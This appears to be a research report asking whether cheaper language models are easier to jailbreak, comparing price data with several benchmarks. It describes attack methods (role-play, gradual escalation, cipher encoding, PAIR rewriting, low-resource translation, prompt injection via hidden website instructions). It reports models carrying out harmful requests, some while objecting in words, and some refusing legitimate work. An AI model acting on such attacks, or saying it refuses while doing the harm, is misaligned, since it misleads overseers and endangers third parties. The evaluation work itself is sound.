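# Are cheaper AI models easier to jailbreak? Evidence across developers

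## What is compared: model prices and resistance to jailbreaks

Companies that sell access to large language models charge by the token, the smallest unit of text that a model recognises. A token can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Prices per token differ greatly between developers, and so does how often their models comply with requests they are meant to refuse. Some cheap models, especially Chinese ones that anyone may download, have complied with such requests far more often than expensive American models, and many readers infer that a low price means weak safeguards.

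Suppose a small firm is choosing between two models for its customer chatbot. One is GPT-5.4, from the American developer OpenAI, and the other is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and advertises the model as one of the company's more affordable ones. DeepSeek charges $0.14 and $0.28 for its model, so GPT-5.4's output costs more than fifty times as much. Sooner or later a customer will ask the chatbot for a convincing phishing email, perhaps in wording meant to get around a refusal. Can the firm infer anything from the price gap about how the two models will respond?

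An answer needs a number for robustness and a number for price, and neither is as easy to come by as it looks.

### Measuring robustness

Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to stop harmful output, including training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to help with a request its safeguards are meant to block. Some models help with such requests when a user asks directly. Harmful compliance means helping with such a request, with or without a jailbreak.

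*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps the two cases apart by measuring each system twice. The baseline unsafe-response rate is the proportion of harmful requests, sent in their original wording, that draw a violating response. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the same proportion under attack:

ASR = violating responses under attack ÷ evaluated responses under attack

Judging a model's resistance to jailbreaks requires both its attack success rate (ASR) and its baseline, the rate at which it complies with harmful requests when no jailbreak is used. A model with an ASR of 60% and a baseline of 55% had few safeguards for the attack to defeat, whereas one with the same ASR and a baseline of 2% refuses almost all harmful requests until someone tries a jailbreak.

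A judge decides which responses count as violating, and it may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. They stress that the judge's verdict is a stand-in for what researchers want to know, which is the verdict an expert would reach using a precise definition of harm.

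Many automated judges first score a response, and the score then determines the verdict. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring scheme from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. A refusal scores zero. For any other response, the judge rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8, which runs from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. The paper counts a response as a success if it scores above 0.5, but that cutoff is a choice, and a different one could change which responses count as successes.

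Suppose two models, A and B, each receive ten harmful requests. Model A refuses four and gives three vague answers (scored 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375), two middling ones (0.625 and 0.75) and one complete one (1.0). Model B refuses six and answers the other four completely, scoring 1.0 on each.

| A response counts as a success if it scores | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 60% | 40% |
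| above 0.5 | 30% | 40% |
| above 0.8 | 10% | 40% |

The responses are the same in all three rows, but model A is the weaker model in the top row and the stronger one in the other two.

Replacing the judge can change the measured success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three open-weight models. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while the scoring judge, with its cutoff of 0.5, counted four (2.7%). The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 were the request itself translated back into English, which contains no refusal but gives no help.

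The number of attempts also affects the ASR. Researchers often count a request as broken if at least one of several responses succeeds. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report ASRs of 1% and 60% for the same model under the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. In their view, two ASRs can help show which system is safer only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity.

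Whether a test is single-turn or multi-turn matters for the same reason. The attacker sends only one message in a single-turn test but continues the conversation after the model replies in a multi-turn test.

Some evaluators measure effort instead of a rate. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a field (the research organisation FAR.AI requires more than 75%), and estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find it. This amount is the cost to jailbreak. It is also in dollars, but it is separate from the price of using the model.

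### Measuring price

The list price is what a provider charges per million input tokens and per million output tokens. A single provider has several list prices. OpenAI charges $0.25 per million tokens for cached input, which is text its servers can reuse from an earlier request. When a prompt to GPT-5.4 exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the whole session. DeepSeek charges one-fiftieth of the usual V4-Flash input price for cached input.

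To put models in order one needs a single figure, and a common way to get it is a blended price, which combines the two standard rates by fixed weights. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, a safety test of 30 models, give input a weight of 0.25 and output a weight of 0.75. For the firm's two candidates this yields:

- GPT-5.4: 0.25 × $2.50 + 0.75 × $15 = $11.875 per million tokens
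- DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 0.25 × $0.14 + 0.75 × $0.28 = $0.245 per million tokens

The more expensive model costs about 48 times as much. If the weights are reversed, as might suit a firm that feeds in long documents and wants short answers, the prices are $5.625 and $0.175 and the ratio falls to 32. When two models are closer in price, the weights can determine which is cheaper. In the archived prices of Bonás and colleagues, Ministral-8B costs $0.10 for both input and output, while GPT-OSS-120B costs $0.039 for input and $0.19 for output. With weights of 0.25 for input and 0.75 for output, Ministral is cheaper, at $0.10 against $0.152. With the weights reversed, GPT-OSS is cheaper, at $0.077 against $0.10. Bonás and colleagues wanted a common index and do not claim that their weights match anyone's real usage.

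A blended price is still a price per token, and buyers pay for finished work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, write the cost of a query as

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

Output tokens include the "thinking" that a reasoning model produces before its visible answer, and models differ widely in how much they produce. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same competition problem about a lottery, and both got it right. GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens, which cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million. Gemini 3 Flash used 12,335, nearly all of them for thinking. These cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million, roughly two and a half times as much as GPT-5.2's despite the much lower list price.

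The first version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* compared eight models on nine sets of tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 55 of 252 pairwise comparisons, or 21.8%. A revised version, with twelve tasks, found reversals in 32%. Thinking explains most of them, since the number of reversals fell by 70% when Chen and colleagues left its cost out of their original results. But there are other causes. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that picks a model for each query, found that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano despite a lower list price, because it splits the same text into about twice as many input tokens and writes longer replies. In the US government's comparison, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.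 Whether a model is cheap therefore depends partly on the task.

### Open weights, closed models and hosts

The developer of an open-weight model releases its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A closed model, such as GPT-5.4, is available only through services that its developer controls or licenses. The company that runs an open-weight model and sells access to it, called the host, is often not the developer, which complicates comparisons of both price and resistance to jailbreaks.

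A model may have no single list price to use in the comparison. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) reports that prices for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, vary substantially between providers, depending on region, supported text length, traffic volume and competition. However, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted open-weight models, found that many hosts charge close to the official rate, though their speeds differ widely.

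The host matters for safety because only some safeguards are part of the model. Refusal training changes the parameters, so every host that downloads the model gets it. Filters and monitoring are separate software, and each host decides whether to run any. An ASR for the bare downloaded model and an ASR for the same model behind a host's filters therefore measure different systems, even if a results table lists both under the same name. Anyone who holds the parameters can also retrain the model to refuse less, which users of a closed service cannot do unless the developer sells that option.

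### Putting price and robustness together

Once each model has a price and an ASR, the usual way to look for a link is a rank correlation. Spearman's ρ (rho) ignores the size of the gaps between models and asks only how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when the orderings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when neither gives much of a clue to the other. Take five invented models, with rank 1 for the lowest price and rank 1 for the lowest ASR:

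| Model | Access | Blended price | ASR | Price rank | ASR rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | open-weight | $0.20 | 70% | 1 | 3 |
| W | open-weight | $0.60 | 85% | 2 | 5 |
| X | open-weight | $1.50 | 80% | 3 | 4 |
| Y | closed | $4.00 | 10% | 4 | 1 |
| Z | closed | $12.00 | 20% | 5 | 2 |

Squaring the difference between each model's two ranks gives 4, 9, 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 32. With *n* models and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), so here ρ = 1 − 192 ÷ 120 = −0.6. The minus sign means that the more expensive models tend to have lower ASRs and so be more robust.

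With only five models, though, 21 of the 120 possible orderings give a ρ of −0.6 or lower, so chance alone would produce a negative correlation at least this strong 17.5% of the time.

The table has a worse problem. The cheapest of the three open-weight models has the lowest ASR in that group, and the cheaper of the two closed models is the more robust. Within each group, then, the link runs, if anything, the other way. The −0.6 comes entirely from the open-weight models being cheap and easy to jailbreak while the closed ones are expensive and robust. Access is a confounder here, a third factor that is linked to both price and robustness and so can create a link between them even if neither affects the other. A model's age or its developer's habits could have the same effect. A buyer who relied on the −0.6 and paid more to move from model Y to model Z would gain no robustness.

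### Two expectations

There are decent reasons to expect cheaper models to be easier to jailbreak. Safety training and red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model before others do, both take staff, data and computing time. Filters may cost the most in the long run, since a filter that is itself a language model adds to the cost of every request it screens. A company that sells tokens at a thin margin has less to spend on all this, and customers who chose it for its price may not reward it for spending more on safety.

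On the other hand, price may be a poor guide to jailbreak resistance because it depends on many other things. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* draws on earlier work which found that price rises roughly in line with size for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* adds the host's operating costs, capacity planning, market position and discounts. Companies also differ in their hardware and the margin they want, and some may sell below cost to win users. Bonás and colleagues call price "a market characteristic, not a measurement of training compute or alignment investment". Refusal training may also cost little compared with pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. If so, a developer could afford to train good refusals into a model sold at almost any price.

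Both expectations rest on reasoning rather than measurement, but they lead to different predictions. If resistance depends on money for safeguards, more expensive models should be harder to jailbreak, even among models of the same age and kind of access. If price mostly reflects size and market position, a careful developer's small, cheap model should resist jailbreaks about as well as its large, expensive one.

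## Studies that test price directly

Very few studies analyze price and harmful compliance together. Lumen-bench, the source of the blended-price formula above, appears to be the only one that covers many developers and reports a correlation between the two. Bonás and colleagues released it in October 2026, and it provides most of the direct evidence on price.

### How Lumen-bench measures harm

The benchmark tests what a model does when it can act as well as talk. Each model plays an office assistant with 21 software tools, all harmless in themselves, for tasks such as looking up records, filtering job candidates, deleting files and sending messages. A simulated user then asks, in a sentence or two, for something plainly wrong, such as showing only male applicants or deleting emails before a court can request them. Bonás and colleagues wrote 108 of these scenarios in Portuguese and had Anthropic's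 Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi.

Every scenario has six versions. One is the bare request. The other five add a sentence of social pressure: a superior wants it done, the deadline is an hour away, everyone in the department does it, the lawyers have approved it, or it only slightly extends something already agreed. Each version runs under two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The "ethical" prompt tells the model to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests, while the "neutral" prompt only describes its role and tools. That gives

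108 scenarios × 5 languages × 6 pressure conditions × 2 prompts = 6,480 trials per model

or 194,400 trials for the 30 models, which come from nine providers. All but 32 of the trials produced a usable result.

A tool call can be harmless. When a user told MiniMax-M2.7 to hide a data breach by deleting the logs, the model refused and used its reporting tool to alert the compliance department. So Bonás and colleagues first set aside calls that only read data or have no real content, which leaves 16,822 trials. A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then reads the request, the reply and the calls, and counts the trial as harmful if the calls carry out the request. In 8.57% of these trials, the judge found that the model had refused or objected in words but made the harmful call anyway. A test based only on the text could have recorded many of these as refusals.

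To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. The human and the judge agreed on whether the action was harmful in 74 cases, or 89.2%. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. The human called 40 cases harmful and the judge 45, and two raters who gave out labels at random in those proportions would agree about 49.8% of the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

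κ = (0.892 − 0.498) ÷ (1 − 0.498) = 0.78

That is good agreement, though it is based on one rater, one language and a small sample. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge labeled the response harmful and the human did not, so the published rates may be somewhat too high. This has little effect on a rank correlation unless the judge errs more often on some models than on others. Judge models from Anthropic and Google agreed with o4-mini about whether a response was harmful on at least 95% of 607 responses.

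### A step at the top

Across the 30 models, Bonás and colleagues found a ρ of −0.378 between blended price and the harmful-action rate, the percentage of trials in which a model carried out the harmful request. More expensive models tended to do less harm, but the link is loose, and the researchers themselves call price a weak predictor. They also sorted the models into four price tiers:

| Tier | Blended price per million tokens | Models | Median harmful-action rate | Range |
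|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39–27.55% |
| Low | $0.32–0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08–42.28% |
| Mid | $1.14–2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05–45.99% |
| Premium | above $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.00–1.50% |

The budget models have lower median harm than either of the next two tiers, and the only large drop comes in the most expensive tier, so harm does not fall steadily as price rises. The worst model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, carried out 45.99% of the requests and costs $1.14, more than 16 of the other models.

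Recalculating ρ from the published prices and rates gives −0.378 again for all 30 models, but only −0.08 for the 24 models outside the premium tier, which is close to no link at all. In this test, price was therefore almost useless for predicting harmful compliance among models priced at $2.28 or less.

Even the gap between premium and cheaper models is narrower than the medians suggest. No premium model exceeded 1.50%, but ten of the 24 cheaper models also stayed below that figure. The premium tier stands out because none of its models had a high rate. If the 30 rates were assigned to the models at random, all six premium models would fall among the 16 lowest only about 1.3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for the pattern, because the pattern was chosen after seeing the data. Five of the six premium models are also closed, so the gap may be due as much to access as to price.

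The premium tier's range also depends on where the price cutoff is set. Qwen3-235B, the most expensive mid-tier model at $2.28, carried out 15.34% of the requests. If the premium tier had included it, that tier's range would have been 0% to 15.34% and its mean would have risen from 0.51% to 2.63%, though its median would still have been only 0.34%.

How the cheaper tiers rank depends on the language. Under the ethical prompt, the budget models carried out 0.81% of the English requests, fewer than the low tier (2.67%) or the mid tier (2.14%). In Hindi, the budget models carried out the most, at 8.43%, compared with 5.62% for the low tier and 5.67% for the mid tier. About half of the budget tier's harmful actions in Hindi came from one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate was 1.23% in English and 40.22% in Hindi. The premium tier stayed at or below 0.05% in all five languages.

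### How much weight ρ can bear

Thirty models are a small sample, so a ρ of −0.378 has a wide margin of error. The usual way to estimate it is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the error is roughly the same size everywhere:

- Transform ρ: atanh(−0.378) = −0.398
- Find the 95% margin: 1.96 ÷ √(30 − 3) = 0.377
- Subtract and add the margin: −0.775 and −0.021
- Transform back: tanh gives −0.65 and −0.02

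The approximate 95% interval therefore runs from −0.65, a fairly strong link, to −0.02, practically none. A common correction for rank correlations widens the margin by about 3% and moves the upper end to −0.01.

The calculation also assumes that the 30 models are independent, which they are not. Alibaba made eight of them and OpenAI made seven, which is half the panel. Models from one company often share training data, methods and rules about what to refuse, so a second model from the same family adds less information than a model from a new developer. If the 30 models provided only as much information as 27 independent ones, the interval would include zero. If they provided only as much as 20, it would run from about −0.70 to +0.08.

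ρ stays negative when calculated in other ways. Reversing the blended-price weights to 0.75 for input and 0.25 for output gives −0.35. Ranking the models without the judge, by how often they made any substantive tool call, gives −0.37.

The archive also records how many tokens each model used, which allows a rough estimate of the cost per task. Ranking the models by that cost weakens ρ to about −0.27, with an interval that includes zero. This estimate is less reliable than the others because Bonás and colleagues warn that exact costs can't be calculated from the token counts, and some counts look inconsistent. For the same set of trials, the archive shows 1.4 million input tokens for one model and 21 million for another.

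### The counterexamples and the benign tasks

Bonás and colleagues stress that price does not determine how a model behaves, and they cite four models as evidence. The last column of this table gives results from a separate test of whether each model could do legitimate work with the same tools.

| Model | Blended price | Harmful-action rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | $0.24 | 0.56% | 81 of 110 |
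| Gemma-4-31B | $0.32 | 0.23% | 95 of 110 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.39 | 0.28% | 51 of 110 |
| Sabiá-4 | $3.25 | 1.22% | 109 of 110 |

Maritaca AI's Sabiá-4 costs more than eight times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 and carried out harmful requests about four times as often, though both rates were low. Over 6,480 trials, Sabiá-4 took 79 harmful actions and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 18. GPT-5.4, the more expensive of the two candidates for the small firm's chatbot, took none. It costs about 31 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, an older relative of the firm's other candidate.

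The last column matters because a model that cannot use the tools would look safe. It would never filter out the female applicants, because it could not filter anyone. To distinguish caution from inability, Bonás and colleagues paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that use the same kind of operation. In one pair, the harmful request is to bribe an inspector and the legitimate one is to pay an authorised invoice. Each model attempted the 11 legitimate tasks in five languages under both system prompts, which made 110 trials per model and 3,300 overall. To pass a trial, a model had to call the right tool with the right details.

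The models completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks, but results varied widely. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro completed all 110 and none of the paired harmful requests, so a model could be both useful and safe on this set. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed fewer than half, which makes its 0.28% less impressive. Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5, a premium model with no harmful actions, completed only 61. A model may have failed a task because it refused or asked a question first rather than because it was incapable, but refusing to pay an authorised invoice still makes an office assistant less useful. Gemma-4-31B is the best of the cheap counterexamples, completing 95 of the legitimate tasks and none of the paired harmful requests.

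Could incompetence explain the price pattern as a whole? It might have hidden a slope, because the budget models completed the fewest legitimate tasks. Adding up the published results by tier gives:

| Tier | Legitimate tasks completed | Harmful requests carried out, all pairs | Harmful requests carried out, where the model completed the legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 73.1% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
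| Low | 83.6% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| Mid | 89.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| Premium | 88.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The results change very little when counting only the pairs in which the model had shown it could do the work. The budget tier still does better than the next two, and the drop still comes at the top tier. But this control covers only 11 of the 108 scenarios and none of the versions with social pressure.

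### What the result leaves open

Lumen-bench contains no jailbreaks, which is its main limit for a reader interested in them. Its users ask for harmful things openly and in ordinary language. The added social pressure is mild. Under the neutral prompt, the bare request succeeded 12.27% of the time. Claiming that the lawyers had approved, the most effective kind of pressure, raised this to 15.10%, while claiming that everyone does it lowered the rate. The benchmark therefore measures something close to the baseline rate of harmful compliance, and GPT-5.4's 0% doesn't show how it would fare against a skilled attacker.

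The operator's instructions also affected the harmful-action rate more than most price differences did. Across all the models, the rate was 2.76% under the ethical prompt and 13.64% under the neutral one, almost five times as high. A firm can add a paragraph of ethical instructions to its system prompt for the price of a few extra input tokens. The per-model rates in the price analysis combine both prompts, so most of the harmful actions they include occurred under the neutral prompt, which had no such instructions.

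The prices are archived snapshots, and some look odd. Qwen3-14B has less than half the parameters of Qwen3-32B, but its archived price is more than twice as high, at $1.14 against $0.52. If Qwen3-14B, the panel's worst model, had cost less than $0.28, it would have been in the budget tier. That tier's median would have risen to about 3.0% and the mid tier's would have fallen to 2.31%, reversing their order and moving ρ further below zero. The flat stretch below the premium tier therefore depends partly on what a few models happened to cost when the researchers saved the prices.

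Three of the four researchers have ties to Maritaca AI, which makes two of the tested models, Sabiá-4 and Sabiazinho-4. There is no obvious sign that this biased the comparison, and they use Sabiá-4 as their example of an expensive model that did worse than cheap ones. They call the price results descriptive and do not claim that a higher price makes a model safer.

### Other comparisons

The closest thing to a second test of price focuses more on security than on harmful requests. For *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) built a game in which 947 people tried to manipulate AI agents, and collected 194,331 different attacks. They ran the 210 strongest against 34 models in ten simulated applications, repeating each attack five times. The resulting vulnerability score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

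Bazinska and colleagues plotted this score against price and saw "only a limited trend", but they give no coefficient. They measured price as the cost of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, and plotted only models they could run reliably through the same provider. Model size made no meaningful difference either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first, ahead of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, when both could reason before answering. Among OpenAI's GPT-5 models, however, the larger ones had better (lower) scores, at 0.28 for GPT-5, 0.31 for GPT-5 mini and 0.38 for GPT-5 nano.

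These attacks were real and often ingenious, so the study is a useful complement to Lumen-bench. But most are prompt injections, in which an attacker tries to take over an agent working for someone else. For instance, an attacker might hide instructions in a travel website so that the agent puts a phishing link into a customer's itinerary. A model can be good at ignoring hidden instructions and still help a user who asks for something dangerous. Only one of the ten applications tests whether a user can make the model produce forbidden content, and that test involves getting a mental-health chatbot to swear.

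Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Among the models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused only half of the attacks. Kodathala draws no conclusion about correlation because the models were so few and so different.

The security company F5 gives each model a score, called CASI, for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* defines a "Cost of Security" as the current cost of running the model relative to that score. In the top ten of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Claude Haiku 5.5 is second, with a CASI score of 94.61 and a Cost of Security of 0.63, and Claude Fable 5.1 is seventh, with 92.30 and 65.01. Among the most robust models, then, a far higher cost did not come with a higher score. The ratio cannot show whether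 cheap models are generally weaker, because a low value may reflect a low price, a high score or both. A top ten also leaves out the weakest models, whose prices a test of the link would need most.

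## Benchmarks that put many developers through the same attacks

Three large benchmarks send every model the same kinds of requests and judge all the answers in the same way, which is necessary for a fair comparison of developers. None of them includes prices, so the price comparisons below are this report's own.

### Single messages and conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security software. They count 15 models, but two are the same xAI Grok model with reasoning switched on and off. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, for a total of 30,090. In the multi-turn test, an attacker that could adapt to the model's replies made 6,986 attacks over 1,456 conversations.

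Single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table groups the models into four approximate price classes, based on each model's place in its developer's lineup rather than exact list prices. Class 1 contains the lightest models, such as those named Nano, Micro, Lite and Fast. Class 2 contains GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku, class 3 contains the standard large models, and class 4 contains Anthropic's Opus models.

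| Model | Price class (1 = cheapest) | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 1 | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 1 | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 1 | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 1 | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2.19–3.64% | 16.20% |
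| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 2.19–3.64% | 13.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 2.19–3.64% | 13.36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2.19–3.64% | 12.97% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1 | 2.19–27.61% | 12.61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 2.19–27.18% | 12.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1 | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A range means that the study's text does not give the exact single-turn rate. The limits follow from three results it does give: no model scored below 2.19%, no Claude model scored above 3.64%, and the scores of Mini and Nano each differed by no more than 15 percentage points between the two tests.

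The cheaper models did worse when the attacker had one message, but it is much less clear whether they also did worse in conversations. If models in the same class count as tied on price, the rank correlation (ρ) between price and multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) is −0.23. With 15 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 40% of the time. For single-turn ASR, ρ is between −0.51 and −0.92, depending on the values of the missing rates. Ranking the models within each class by exact price could move the multi-turn figure to anywhere from −0.49 to +0.06, and the single-turn figure to anywhere from −0.29 to nearly −1.

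Two models go against the expected pattern in the multi-turn test. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, from the cheapest class, has the lowest ASR of all, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a standard large model, has an ASR of 73.35%. A firm choosing between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests, because GPT-5.4 has a much lower ASR on single messages (2.74% against 34.05%) but a much higher one in conversations (24.68% against 7.89%).

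That reversal does not show that Nova 2 Lite becomes harder to jailbreak as a conversation continues, because the two tests use different attacks, and a model can resist some kinds better than others. The single-turn attacks succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. In the multi-turn test, the categories with high success rates included murder, environmental destruction and attempts to extract hidden instructions.

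The attacker's strategy mattered much less than the choice of model. Conley and Chang compared five strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over all models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, the strongest and weakest models were at least 79 points apart.

Conley and Chang count success per attack, but an average conversation contains about 4.8 attacks, so an attacker who needs only one success per conversation would succeed more often than the table's rates. If the attacks on Nova 2 Lite were independent, its 7.89% success rate would mean at least one success in about a third of conversations. The real share is probably lower because each attack builds on the last, though still higher than 7.89%.

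The same clustering makes small differences unreliable. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations, so a two-point gap between two Claude models could easily be chance.

The study's rates are also a limited guide for buyers. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might add. Cisco's team picked many of the prompts because they tend to succeed, so an ASR of 30% does not mean that 30% of real attacks would work. The study gives no figures on how often its judges agree with human experts.

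Closed access does not guarantee a low ASR either. Cisco compares the results with its earlier test of eight open-weight models, in which the highest multi-turn ASR was 92.78%, for Mistral Large-2, only a few points above that of Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Cisco also suggests that ASR rises more from single-turn to multi-turn tests for developers that publicly emphasise capability than for those that emphasise safety. That may be right, but Cisco does not measure developers' emphasis, and five companies are too few to test the idea.

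### The same list price with and without reasoning

The two rows for Grok 4.1 Fast are the cleanest comparison in the study because they share the same developer, attacks and judge. Multi-turn ASR fell from 88.30% with reasoning off to 43.47% with reasoning on, and single-turn ASR fell from 34.15% to 23.98%.

The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4.1 Fast have the same list price, so a ranking by list price could not predict the 45-point difference between them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast (Non-Reasoning)* lists $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Dataconomy's *Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning)* gives the same prices for the reasoning version. The two versions may be the same model. Willison's *Grok 4 Fast* explains that the preceding version used one set of weights for both modes, and a setting in the request chose between them.

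The cost per task does differ. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* describes that version as skipping the thinking tokens, and xAI charges for every token used. Suppose a customer's question takes 1,000 input tokens and 500 tokens of visible answer, and that reasoning adds 2,000 tokens of thinking:

- Reasoning off: 1,000 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 + 500 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.045 cents
- Reasoning on: the same, plus 2,000 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.145 cents

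The more robust setting costs about three times as much in this example. The token counts are invented because Conley and Chang do not report how much Grok wrote, and a harder question could need far more reasoning. Even so, Grok's answer with reasoning would cost about a seventh of a cent, while GPT-5.4 would cost one cent for the same question without reasoning.

When measured by cost per task, this contrast fits the expectation that robustness costs money. However, the buyer is paying for extra computation on each answer, rather than a high list price that might fund better safety training. The contrast also comes from only one model, and reasoning did not make that model safe. With reasoning, Grok still had the third-highest multi-turn ASR in the study, at 43.47%. A buyer who sees only the name "Grok 4.1 Fast" and its price would not know which of the two rates applies.

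### Cheap models against three kinds of jailbreak

The Chinese models that prompted the suspicion about low prices are missing from Cisco's study. They do appear in a larger benchmark from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 open-weight and closed models, covering safety, security and privacy. Three of the tests measure resistance to jailbreaks:

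- Jailbroken uses prepared manipulations, such as role-play and instructions that set a model's wish to be helpful against its safety training.
- Cipher disguises the request in a code or an unusual encoding, to see whether the safeguards recognise it.
- PAIR gives the job to a second language model, which keeps rewriting the request in search of a version that works.

Each test measures the percentage of attacks the model resisted, and the jailbreak score is the average of the three. A score of 70 therefore means an average ASR of 30%.

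Deniz and colleagues shorten model names in their results tables and give the full identifiers only in an appendix. The model labelled "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and "Grok 4" is Grok 4 Fast. These differences matter when attaching prices to the scores. According to Willison, Grok 4 Fast cost $0.20 for input and $0.50 for output, while the full Grok 4 cost $3 and $15. With the blended-price weights from Lumen-bench, the prices are $0.425 and $12, so a reader who took the "Grok 4" label literally would overstate the price by a factor of about 28.

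| Model tested | Access | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Jailbreak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | open-weight | 99.00 | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open-weight | 98.00 | 99.79 | 98.72 | 98.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 96.00 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 98.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open-weight | 88.00 | 99.79 | 87.98 | 91.92 |
| GPT-5 mini | closed | 75.00 | 98.82 | 96.80 | 90.21 |
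| Grok 4.1 Fast | closed | 38.00 | 99.10 | 97.12 | 78.07 |
| Gemma4-31B | open-weight | 47.00 | 98.34 | 75.42 | 73.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 20.00 | 94.90 | 96.15 | 70.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 11.11 | 83.13 | 61.13 | 51.79 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 5.00 | 84.21 | 64.85 | 51.35 |
| Llama3.3-70B | open-weight | 2.00 | 78.72 | 62.70 | 47.81 |

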